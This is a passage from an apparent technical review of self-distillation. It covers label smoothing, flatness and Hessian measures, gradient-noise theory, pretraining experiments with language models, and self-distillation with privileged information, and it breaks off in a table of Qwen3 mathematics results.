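### Less data for the student

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of data to separate the explanations. Their teachers saw a whole dataset and their students only part of it. On CIFAR-100, they compared distillation with label smoothing:

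| Share of the data the student saw | Accuracy with hard labels | Gain from label smoothing (points) | Gain from distillation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Lanzillotta and colleagues reject the view that distillation is a form of label smoothing. But most of the table does not bear on self-distillation, because a teacher trained on ten times as much data has information its student lacks. Only the last row compares models trained on equal amounts of data. In that row, distillation gained four times as much as smoothing, whereas Yuan and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained about equally from both. As in Zhang and Sabuncu's comparison, distillation's advantage over smoothing could come from the variation in the teacher's confidence or from the information in its outputs about which classes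 are similar.

They also found that students that agreed more with their teachers gained more. This appears to be the opposite of Stanton and colleagues' result, but the two findings are compatible. When data is scarce, the teacher is much better than a student trained on labels alone could be, as in distillation from an ensemble, so the student gains by copying it. In self-distillation on equal data, the teacher has no such advantage. The correlation also combines results from different dataset sizes, and with less data, a teacher is more useful and agreement has more room to increase.

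Their measurements of internal features give the multi-view theory some support. On images, distilled students' features were more like the teacher's than those of label-trained students were, especially when data were scarce. Distilled students with different random seeds also resembled each other more, even though they had seen only the teacher's outputs. In language models, however, the distilled student's features were often less like the teacher's than the label-trained student's were.

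## Measurements of flat minima and of training speed

The last two explanations are about the training process. The flat-minima explanation is that a distilled student ends up at a flatter minimum than its teacher. The easier-optimization explanation is that the student reaches the same minimum it would have reached by training on labels, but sooner.

### What flatness measures

A network's training loss depends on all of its weights, and the *Hessian* H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to them. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about

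½ δᵀHδ

Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature of the loss along one direction. Suppose a model with two weights has Hessian eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1. Moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 along the first direction and by 0.0005 along the second. The largest eigenvalue measures the curvature along the steepest direction. The *trace*, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, measures the effect of random changes to the weights. Noise with variance σ² in every weight raises the loss by ½σ² times the trace, on average. The largest eigenvalue and the trace are both small at a flat minimum.

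The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss on new data has a similar shape to the training loss but a slightly different minimum. If the two minima are 0.1 apart, the model's extra loss on new data is 0.05 when the shift is along the steep direction and 0.0005 when it is along the flat one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, describe a related argument based on description length. A flat minimum tolerates imprecise weights, so the weights can be written with fewer digits, and models with short descriptions tend to overfit less.

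### Students, teachers and SAM

Pham and colleagues estimated the trace and largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian for ResNet18 and VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After one round of self-distillation, both were lower for the student than for the teacher. In further rounds, they fluctuated around the first student's values. This fits the finding that most of the accuracy gain comes in the first round.

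However, it doesn't fit the fall in accuracy in the second round without strong augmentation. If the later students' minima were about as flat as the first student's, flatness alone cannot have produced the first student's gain.

Pham and colleagues also trained networks with *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), which seeks flat minima directly. At each step, SAM looks for a nearby setting of the weights with a high loss and updates the network to lower the loss there. On CIFAR-10, the self-distilled students were flatter than the SAM networks, but SAM raised accuracy more. These are the gains over the teacher in percentage points, with the best of three mixing weights for the student:

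| Network | Strong augmentation | First-round student | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| VGG16 | No | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The success of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is some of the better evidence that seeking flatness helps. But the student reached a flatter minimum than SAM did without gaining more, which suggests that flatness is not the main reason for the student's gain.

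The results on SVHN, the house-number dataset, are harder still to reconcile with the explanation:

| Model | Accuracy | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23% | 198 | 9.2 |
| Round 1 | 95.94% | 206 | 11.2 |
| Round 2 | 95.67% | 99 | 8.3 |
| Round 3 | 95.17% | 272 | 12.9 |

The first student was the most accurate of the four models, but it was slightly sharper than its teacher by both measures. The second student was by far the flattest but less accurate than the first. The third was both the sharpest and the least accurate, as the explanation would predict. These results come from one network with no reported spread, so they are weak evidence for or against the explanation, but they show that a student can improve on its teacher without being flatter.

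Teachers trained with strong augmentation also break the pattern. They had a higher trace and a higher largest eigenvalue than those trained without it, but were 1.6 to 1.8 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. This may be because curvature depends on confidence. In a two-class model trained with cross-entropy, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the labelled class. It is 0.001 at p = 0.999 and 0.048 at p = 0.95. A network that has memorized its labels with near certainty can therefore look very flat, and augmentation makes such certainty harder to reach. However, confidence is unlikely to explain why students are flatter than their teachers, because soft labels usually make a student less certain of the training labels, which by itself would make it sharper.

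Pham and colleagues describe their measurements as consistent with the theory of uneven regularization in kernel models. But in kernel regression with squared error, the Hessian of the training loss depends only on the inputs. The teacher and student have the same inputs, so they are equally flat, yet the student can still be more accurate. At least in these models, then, self-distillation can work without increasing flatness.

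### Rescaling the weights

In 2017, five years before these measurements, Dinh and colleagues had shown that sharpness can change while the function a network computes stays the same. Take a network with one hidden unit and two positive weights, whose output for a positive input x is w₂ · w₁ · x. If x = 1 and the target is 1, the loss is

½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Any pair of weights with a product of 1 is a minimum. The Hessian there has one nonzero eigenvalue, w₁² + w₂², which is also its trace. This value is 2 when both weights equal 1 and about 100 when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The two networks make identical predictions for every input, so they generalize equally well, although one is about 50 times sharper.

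The same rescaling works in any network with ReLU units, because ReLU turns an input ten times as large into an output ten times as large. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent one whose largest eigenvalue, and hence trace, is arbitrarily large. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Defining flatness as the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum does not help either, because this volume is infinite for every minimum in their setting.

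In ResNet18, batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weights by 10 has almost no effect on the predictions but divides the curvature in those weights by 100. A student's minimum could therefore look flatter than its teacher's just because the student's weights are larger. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the objection by Dinh and colleagues, but they compare the trace and largest eigenvalue without adjusting for the scale of the weights.

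This objection concerns how flatness is measured, and leaves open whether the minima that training finds generalize better when they are flat. Dinh and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found such a tendency. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several measures that avoid the objection because rescaling cannot change them. It applied them to image networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and to pretrained image and text models fine-tuned for new tasks. In several cases, the sharper models did consistently better on data from a different distribution than the training set. So even with measures that correct for scale, it is not a general rule that flatter minima generalize better.

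### Adding noise to the weights

A more direct test of flatness is to disturb a network's weights and measure how much its performance drops. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Be Your Own Teacher*, added random noise to the weights of networks trained with and without self-distillation, and performance dropped less with self-distillation. But this test is also sensitive to rescaling, because noise of a fixed size disturbs large weights proportionally less than small ones.

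Zhang and colleagues also use "self-distillation" for a different procedure from the one studied so far. They attach extra classifiers to the intermediate layers of a single network and train all the classifiers together in one run. The final classifier acts as a teacher for the shallower ones and learns only from the original labels.

Most of the gain in the final classifier's accuracy came from adding the extra classifiers. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary ResNet50 reached 77.68%. Adding extra classifiers trained only on labels raised this to 80.27%, and adding distillation raised it to 80.56%. Across the four ResNets that Zhang and colleagues compared this way, the total gain was 1.6 to 3.3 points, of which distillation contributed only 0.2 to 0.3. The extra classifiers may therefore also be responsible for much of the robustness to noise, so the test provides little evidence about what a separate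 teacher's soft labels do.

### The same solution with less noise

Xie and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that distillation leads to the same model as training on labels. Their main results concern *generalized linear models*, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The teacher sees all inputs x, while the student sees only some of them, v. The teacher is perfect, meaning that it predicts E[y|x], the average label of all examples with inputs x.

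The student learns by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which updates the weights after each randomly drawn example or small batch. For one example, the gradient is

(student's prediction − target) · v

If the target is the original label, part of this gradient is random, because examples with the same inputs can have different labels. Replacing the label with the teacher's prediction removes that randomness and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Both methods therefore converge to the same weights γ*. Xie and colleagues proved that after a large number of steps t, the average of the weights over those steps is approximately normally distributed around γ*, with covariance

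- H⁻¹CH⁻¹ / t for training on labels
- H⁻¹C′H⁻¹ / t for pure distillation

where H is the Hessian at γ*, and C and C′ measure the gradient noise there. The two are related by

C = C′ + E[Var(y|x) · vvᵀ]

The last term is the label variance, and distillation removes all of it. If the inputs determine the label completely, the term is zero and distillation is no faster.

Suppose each label is y = 2v + u + e, where v and u are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and e is a random error with variance 4. The student uses only v and has one coefficient, whose best value is 2. At that value, the student's predictions differ from the labels by u + e, which has variance 5. The teacher predicts 2v + u, so the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by only u, which has variance 1. Here H is 1, and the expected squared error of the coefficient after t steps is about 5/t with labels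 and 1/t with distillation. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 500 steps with labels and 100 with distillation.

The theorem extends to repeated passes over a fixed dataset, where the teacher is the model that best fits the training labels. In self-distillation, the student trains on the same inputs as the teacher, so it converges to the teacher itself. It does so quickly, but it cannot outperform a fully trained teacher.

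This does not contradict the ridge regression results, because the theorem assumes no penalty on large coefficients. Without one, fitting a model to its own predictions returns the same predictions, so S(S(y)) = S(y) in the notation used earlier. With a ridge penalty, the second fit shrinks the predictions again, so the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The disagreement between the two explanations is therefore largely about how much regularization, explicit or implicit, real training involves.

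Xie and colleagues also analysed a problem with no label noise, in which the student approximates a large matrix using only its top eigenvector. The student has to suppress every other direction. The teacher keeps the matrix's top r eigenvectors and sets the remaining eigenvalues to zero. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, the speed of suppression along a direction with eigenvalue 0.7 depends on the difference, 0.3. If the teacher has set that eigenvalue to zero, the difference is 1 and suppression is about three times as fast. Distillation and ordinary training again have the same solutions, but distillation needs fewer steps if the matrix is large enough for the desired precision.

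### Tests on clothing images and GPT-2

Xie and colleagues tested the first theory on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images in ten classes. They trained logistic regression models on the images' principal components, giving the teacher all of the components and the students 100, 300 or 500. In all three cases, distillation approached the final solution in fewer steps than training on labels, even at the learning rate that worked best for labels. With 500 components, the best learning rate for distillation was almost twice as high, as one would expect if its gradients were less noisy. The experiment measured distance from the solution, so it supports the claim about speed but does not test whether distillation makes the final model more accurate.

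The language-model experiment used GPT-2 medium as the teacher and GPT-2 small as the student. Label variance cannot be observed directly in text, so the researchers substituted the uncertainty of a trained model's next-word predictions. They sorted web text into 13 subsets, from the most to the least predictable, and trained a distilled and an ordinary student on each. Halfway through training, three-quarters of the way through and at the end, they took the higher of the two students' validation losses and counted how many steps each student had needed to reach it. The distilled student needed fewer steps on every subset, and its advantage was largest on the least predictable text.

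The theory predicts this trend, but the teachers had other advantages. They were larger than the students and trained on about 6.1 billion tokens (words or word fragments) from each subset, compared with 2.5 billion for the students. A distilled student could have learned faster because its teacher was a stronger model, and this advantage might also matter most on text that is hard to predict. The experiment also ended well before either student could have converged, so it cannot show that both would have reached the same solution.

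### Imperfect teachers and gradient noise

A teacher does not have to be perfect to reduce gradient noise. Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction*, studied self-distillation with the mixed loss. In linear and logistic regression, the gradient of that loss for one example is

(student's ordinary gradient) − ξ · (teacher's ordinary gradient)

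where both ordinary gradients use the original label. A random error in that label affects both in the same way, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of it. The cost is a bias: unless the teacher is already at the minimum, its average gradient is not zero, and subtracting it pulls the student towards the teacher.

With a fixed learning rate, SGD keeps moving around the minimum, at a distance that depends on the learning rate and the gradient noise. Suppose a model consists of a single number, fitted to labels with mean 0 and variance 1, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards a random label. In the long run, its expected squared error is 0.053. Take this model as the teacher and set ξ = 0.5. The student has half of the teacher's error and half of the noise, so its expected squared error is 0.026. At ξ = 1, the student copies the teacher and the error is 0.053 again.

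The student in this example outperforms its teacher only because the learning rate was too high for precise convergence, not because of flatness or new features. Halving the learning rate would also have reduced the error to 0.026.

Safaryan and colleagues proved more generally that, for a suitable ξ, distillation converges at the same rate as ordinary SGD but then fluctuates closer to the minimum when the teacher is better. A perfect teacher removes this noise entirely, and a very poor one gives no benefit. They confirmed this with linear classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained network. An intermediate ξ gave the lowest training loss when the teacher was trained by SGD, but a higher ξ was always better when the teacher was very close to the minimum. The benefit was also larger at higher learning rates.

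In a further test, they removed the bias by adding back ξ times the teacher's average gradient over the whole dataset. The gradient noise was about the same as with ordinary self-distillation, but the training loss fell further. In these experiments, the bias towards the teacher's predictions therefore slowed the student's progress on the training set. Under the regularization explanation, that same bias is what makes the student more accurate on new data.

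The gradient formula is only approximate for deep networks. In a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the true and approximate gradients stayed well correlated, especially when ξ was small. More seriously, the teacher's gradient is zero on any example it fits perfectly, so a teacher that has memorized its labels should have no effect. Yet Nagarajan and colleagues' ResNet-56 teacher had fitted almost all of its CIFAR-100 labels, and its student was still two points more accurate. A network can classify an image correctly without being certain, so some gradient noise may have remained, but probably too little to explain that gain.

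### When a faster student looks like a better one

If training stops before convergence, a faster method produces a more accurate model. In the example with one coefficient, the label-trained student's expected squared error after 100 steps is 0.05 and the distilled student's is 0.01. Someone who compared the two then would conclude that distillation generalizes better. After 10,000 steps, the errors are 0.0005 and 0.0001, and the difference would be too small to notice. This would fit the finding, cited by Xie and colleagues, that distilled language models have no advantage over label-trained ones when data are plentiful.

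However, if the teacher starts to overfit late in training, a student that moves faster towards the same solution starts to overfit sooner, and may be less accurate than the teacher if both stop at the same point.

The obvious test is to train both teacher and student for a long time. In their experiments with repeated rounds on CIFAR-10, Pham and colleagues trained every model for 600 epochs, lowered the learning rate gradually and kept the version with the highest test accuracy. The long training gave slow learners time to catch up. Keeping the best version meant that fast learners were not penalized for overfitting at the end, and the falling learning rate would have removed most of the remaining gradient noise. With strong augmentation, the first ResNet18 student still beat its teacher.

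A difference in speed could still matter in such networks if it affected which solution they reached. The theorems cannot show whether it does, because every solution is equally good in both of the models that Xie and colleagues studied. They suggest future work on problems where gradient descent can get stuck at worse solutions.

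## Self-distillation in language-model pretraining

If distillation only speeds up training, as in Xie and colleagues' theorem, its advantage should fade as data and training time grow. Language-model pretraining is a good test because researchers can vary the amount of text enormously. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Researchers usually measure success by the cross-entropy loss per token on held-out text and by *perplexity*, which is e raised to that loss. Lower is better for both, and reducing the loss by 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1%.

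### When text is scarce

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a model when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but allowed many passes over it. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, models with 300 million parameters (300M) overfitted after too many passes. The best 300M model was trained for 16 passes with a weight decay of 1.6 and reached a loss of 3.57. Larger models reached lower losses, and a curve fitted to four model sizes levelled off at 3.43, the estimated loss of an infinitely large model.

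For self-distillation, they sampled text from a trained 300M model. They then trained a new 300M model from scratch on one part real text to three parts generated text. They did the same with text from an ensemble of eight models, using nine parts generated text:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 300M teacher | 3.71 |
| Best 300M model trained on real text | 3.57 |
| Self-distilled 300M student | 3.43 |
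| Estimated limit of larger models trained on real text | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of eight 300M models | 3.32 |
| 300M student of the ensemble | 3.36 |

The teacher is worse than the best 300M model because its settings were chosen to suit an ensemble. But the student also beats the best 300M model, by 0.14 in loss, or 13% lower perplexity. Poor tuning of weight decay, learning rate or the number of passes therefore cannot explain the gain. Kim and colleagues did not try dropout, a regularizer that switches off random units during training, though they expected it to help. The student's average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks was 60.5%, about the same as the 60.7% of a regularized 1.4B-parameter model.

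Unlike in the self-distillation described so far, the student here trains on new passages generated by the teacher, not on the teacher's probabilities for the real text. Each token in these passages is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student gets new inputs as well as new labels, a case the formula S(S(y)) does not cover.

The student needed real text to outperform its teacher. With equal numbers of training tokens, a student trained on half real and half generated text reached 3.44, while one trained only on generated text reached 4.07, much worse than the teacher's 3.71. Even with unlimited generated text, a perfect student would only match the teacher.

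### Regularization or an implicit ensemble?

The student's best weight decay was 0.1, compared with 1.6 for direct training, which suggests that the generated text acted as a regularizer. Soft labels on existing text may not have this effect. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled a 1.7B teacher into a 135M student, using 16 passes over 262 million tokens. Of the weight decays they tried, 1.0 worked best, close to the 0.8 that Kim and colleagues found best for training a 150M model directly. The generated text may therefore regularize the student more than the teacher's probabilities do, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

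Kim and colleagues found that a better teacher didn't produce a better student. The student reached a loss of 3.44 with the 3.57-loss teacher, no better than with the 3.71-loss teacher. This seems to count against the view that students gain from accurate soft labels, because a lower cross-entropy means that the teacher's probabilities are closer to the true ones. But this is only one comparison, and the student was trained on samples from those probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

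Kim and colleagues favour Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, in which a self-distilled student is an implicit ensemble of two networks. In their experiments, the gap between an ensemble's loss and the limit it approached as models were added was roughly inversely proportional to the number of models. By that rule, an ensemble of two 300M models would have a loss of about 3.46 with the best settings for a single model, or 3.49 with the teacher's settings. The student's loss of 3.43 is slightly lower than either, so something besides combining two models' features probably contributed.

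A follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), tested ensembles of self-distilled students. Small ensembles of students beat small ensembles of ordinary models, but as the number of members grew, both approached the same limit, a loss of 3.32. The multi-view theory predicts this because a large enough ensemble already has every feature, but so does any theory in which self-distillation reduces random differences between training runs, because averaging removes those too. Training on rephrased versions of the documents lowered the limit by at least 0.12, so added text can reduce the loss further than averaging alone.

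### When text is plentiful

Large models usually see most of their training text only once, which leaves less overfitting to correct. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) studied this case with 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8.0 billion parameters and trained on 10, 30, 50, 80, 100 or 300 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student that trained on 50 billion tokens, and no model saw the same text twice.

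For every teacher, Lu and Liu tried six mixing weights from 0.2 to 1 and compared the students with the same model trained on labels alone. They measured perplexity on held-out pages from the training collection (in-domain) and on 11 other collections (out-of-distribution), and accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the relative improvements for some of the teachers, with negative numbers where distillation did harm:

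| Teacher size | Teacher's tokens | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-distribution perplexity | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 10B | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B | 30B | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B | 50B | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7B | 300B | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B | 10B | −1.4% | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| 1.7B | 50B | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B | 300B | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
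| 8.0B | 50B | +3.9% | +7.3% | +3.2% |
| 8.0B | 300B | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The 1.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens matches the student in size and training budget. Distilling from it improved all three measures slightly. The 1.5% accuracy gain, for instance, is relative to a baseline of about 40%, so it amounts to roughly 0.6 percentage points.

The table slightly overstates distillation's gains because Lu and Liu used the evaluation results to pick the best ξ separately for each measure. With a single ξ of 0.2 for all three measures, the equal teacher's gains were 1.0%, 3.0% and 1.5%, so picking ξ separately made little difference.

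The weight itself mattered much more. Under pure distillation, the equal teacher made the student worse by 5.9%, 5.6% and 0.9%. Pure distillation was nearly always worse than the best mixture, and the gap was largest for weak teachers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by contrast, pure self-distillation often helped. One likely reason is that those teachers had already been trained on every label their students gave up. Here the teacher and student were trained on different samples from the same collection of text, so discarding the student's labels lost information that the teacher did not have.

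The same difference in data means that the equal teacher is not a strict case of self-distillation, because its predictions could carry information from text the student was not trained on. Those predictions helped much less than training directly on more text, though. Doubling the training text from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens lowered a 1.7B model's in-domain perplexity from 12.2 to 11.2, or about 8%, while a teacher trained on another 50 billion tokens lowered it by 1%.

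### Smaller teachers

A 0.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens was worse than the label-trained student on every kind of text, yet distilling from it improved the student's out-of-distribution perplexity by an average of 1.6%. Most of that improvement came from three of the 11 text collections, two of computer code and one of mathematics. On CodeSearchNet, a collection of code, the teacher's perplexity was 30.6 and the label-trained student's was 20.8, but the distilled student reached 19.4. Distillation hardly changed the student's perplexity on news articles and Wikipedia.

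Lu and Liu also varied the student's size, training every model on 50 billion tokens. Distilling the 0.7B teacher into an 8.0B student worsened in-domain perplexity by 3.2% and accuracy by 0.3% but improved out-of-distribution perplexity by 1.4%. When the teacher and student were the same size, distillation improved all three measures at every size. The out-of-distribution gain rose from 0.5% for 0.7B models to 7.1% for 8.0B models, which had far fewer tokens per parameter. The in-domain gain did not follow this trend and never exceeded 1.2%.

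The weakest teachers hurt even at ξ = 0.2, the lowest weight tried. A still lower weight might have done less harm.

### When direct training catches up

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that distillation beats direct training when the student has a modest number of tokens, but that direct training always overtakes it given enough data or compute. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, mostly without repetition. They used pure distillation, with teachers trained on a separate part of the data.

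Similarly, students larger than their teachers outperformed them with a moderate amount of data, but with more data their loss rose again towards the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues explain that a larger student can represent its teacher's function, so if it sees enough of the teacher's outputs, it eventually copies that function, including its mistakes. They add that this does not explain why the student outperformed its teacher at first.

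They also fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and its teacher's loss. When extrapolated to unlimited data, the formula predicts that a student with the best possible teacher will match the loss of direct training, and that a student with any other teacher will have a higher loss. This prediction resembles Xie and colleagues' theorem, but it is weaker evidence than the training runs. The formula calculates the student's loss by adding a positive amount to the teacher's loss, so it cannot describe the students that outperformed their teachers.

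Busbridge and colleagues found that if the compute budget has to cover training the teacher, direct training gives a better model than distillation at every budget. Distillation makes sense when a teacher already exists or will be used to train several students.

### Reconciling the results

The experiments differ in several ways that affect the outcome:

| | Kim and colleagues | Lu and Liu | Busbridge and colleagues |
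|---|---|---|---|
| Student's real text | 200M tokens, read 16 times | 50B tokens, read once | Up to 512B tokens, little repetition |
| Teacher's text | The same | Another sample from the same collection | A separate part of the data |
| What the student learns from | Real and generated text | Real labels and teacher's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities only |
| Result for in-domain text | 13% lower perplexity than the best direct training | 1% lower perplexity with an equal teacher | Direct training wins with enough data |

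The amount of text accounts for much of the disagreement. Lu and Liu repeated their experiment with 300 billion tokens for the teacher, the student and the baseline, keeping ξ at 0.2. The equal teacher's in-domain gain fell from 1.0% to 0.2%, in line with Busbridge and colleagues. Busbridge and colleagues listed repetition of the data among the possible reasons their results differed from those of an image study by Beyer and colleagues (2022), in which distillation worked best over many passes.

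The size of the gain also depends on the measure. In the same experiment with 300 billion tokens, the out-of-distribution gain fell only from 3.0% to 2.8%, and the accuracy gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. A student can therefore have almost no advantage on the kind of text it trained on and still do better elsewhere. Busbridge and colleagues based their formula on in-domain loss and found that, by this measure, a teacher's own loss determines how useful it is. Lu and Liu found the same for in-domain perplexity but not for the other two measures.

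Pure distillation explains some of the remaining difference. At 20 tokens per parameter, Busbridge and colleagues' 1.82B student beat direct training only when its teacher had used more compute than the student. An equal teacher likewise harmed Lu and Liu's 1.7B student at ξ = 1. The gain at ξ = 0.2 is consistent with these results because that student still learned mostly from real labels.

### What the patterns favour

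The regularization explanation fits the results on scarce text best. The gain was large where models overfitted, and the student needed much less weight decay. The easier-optimization explanation fits the shrinking in-domain gains on plentiful text. It does not fit the result that the student beat the best 300M model, because more passes over the real text eventually made directly trained models worse.

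Menon and colleagues' account of soft labels predicts the crossover that Busbridge and colleagues observed. Most sentences can continue in many ways, so the actual next token is a noisy label. A teacher's probabilities help until there is enough text for the teacher's errors to matter more than this noise. These experiments also roughly met the requirement in Menon and colleagues' theorem for separate training data.

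Lu and Liu argue against regularization as the explanation because distillation helped most on tokens that were hard for the label-trained model to predict, whereas label smoothing should help most on easy ones. This is evidence against label smoothing as the explanation, but they calculated its benefit from a formula instead of training a model with it. Other regularizers might not share that pattern; uneven shrinkage, for example, could help most where predictions are least certain.

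They also report that perplexity improved by 30–40% on tokens that were among the teacher's ten most likely but not the label-trained model's. They take this as evidence that the teacher supplied new information. But choosing tokens on which one model failed favours any other model, even a second one trained on the same labels, so that second model would be a fairer baseline.

None of these explanations accounts for the out-of-distribution gain that remained at 300 billion tokens, because their theorems concern new data from the same distribution as the training data. The multi-view and flat-minima explanations are largely untested in pretraining. Testing them would require measuring the students' features and the curvature of their loss. The exact kernel results also have not been tested directly. A direct test would train a student the same size as its teacher on the teacher's probabilities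 for the same repeated text.

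## Language models that teach themselves with extra information

Much of the 2026 research on self-distillation uses the newer sense of the term, in which the teacher is the student model with extra information in its prompt. After pretraining, researchers train the student to make the same predictions without that information.

Given a question x, the student first writes an answer y. The teacher does not write an answer. It receives the question, the extra information c and the student's answer, and it gives its own probabilities for every token of that answer. The loss is

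Σ_t KL( student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | x, c, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the student is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `range(1, n + 1)` and receives the feedback "Don't include n." The teacher is the same model with this feedback in its prompt. It gives a lower probability to the tokens that include n and nearly the same probability to the rest. The training signal for a token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and the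 teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −2.2, and training makes "+ 1" less likely.

The SDPO method uses error messages and successful answers from the student's other attempts. OPSD, the method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, uses a reference solution.

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, unlike in ordinary self-distillation. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that if the prompts and settings were also identical, the loss would start at zero. A model naturally does better with the solution in its prompt, but how that could help the student with other questions needs explaining.

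### The argument from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes answers that earn a reward more likely. A model's *policy* is its distribution over answers, and the *policy gradient* is the direction of weight change that raises the expected reward fastest. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It gives every token in an answer the same credit, whereas self-distillation gives each token its own signal.

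Suppose the reward R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a penalty of strength β discourages moving away from the current policy π, the best policy is

π*(y) = π(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, a model that is right 20% of the time becomes right 40% of the time. Every correct answer becomes about twice as likely, and every wrong one becomes about a quarter less likely.

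Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, assume that the informed teacher approximates π*. If it does, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, proved that matching the teacher moves the student in exactly the direction of the policy gradient. The gradient of KL(π ‖ π*) is the average over the student's answers of

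(log Z − R(y)/β) · ∇ log π(y)

The log Z term drops out because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the model's own answers. The remaining gradient is −1/β times the policy gradient, so reducing the divergence raises the expected reward.

To check the assumption, Shenfeld and colleagues gave a 7B model a demonstration for each problem in a tool-use task. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 100%, and its predictions stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. But training uses the teacher's scores for the student's answer, and a model can solve a problem with help yet score answers badly. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found this in three Qwen3 models. On hard mathematics problems, seeing the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. But when the teacher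 judged whether partial answers were correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 26% of those containing an error. Its token probabilities did not reliably favour correct answers either.

### Results on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues reported an accuracy of 48.8% for SDPO and 41.2% for GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. They trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only half of the tests that check each program. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. These are the changes in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points, averaged over four seeds:

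| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

With SDPO, the models learned to solve the training problems but did not improve on new ones. Halving an already small training set made overfitting more likely, but models trained with GRPO on the same half still improved on new problems.

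Science questions gave a similar result. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the subject it trained on from 49.6% to 66.1%, and GRPO raised it to 67.0%, averaged over four sciences and tool use. Training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it by about one point.

The largest model in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments had 14 billion parameters, and larger models might do better. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and attributed this to larger models making better use of information in their prompts.

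### Does the reference solution matter?

OPSD's teacher often has a second advantage. Qwen3 models can write a long reasoning trace before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. In the main OPSD setup, the teacher uses thinking mode and the student does not.

To separate the two advantages, Adhinarta and colleagues varied the teacher's mode and gave it the correct solution, no solution or the solution to a different problem. These are Qwen3-8B's average accuracies on three mathematics competitions:

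| Teacher | Solution in its prompt | Student answering directly | Student in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Thinking | Correct | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| Thinking | None | 44.6% | 65.3% |
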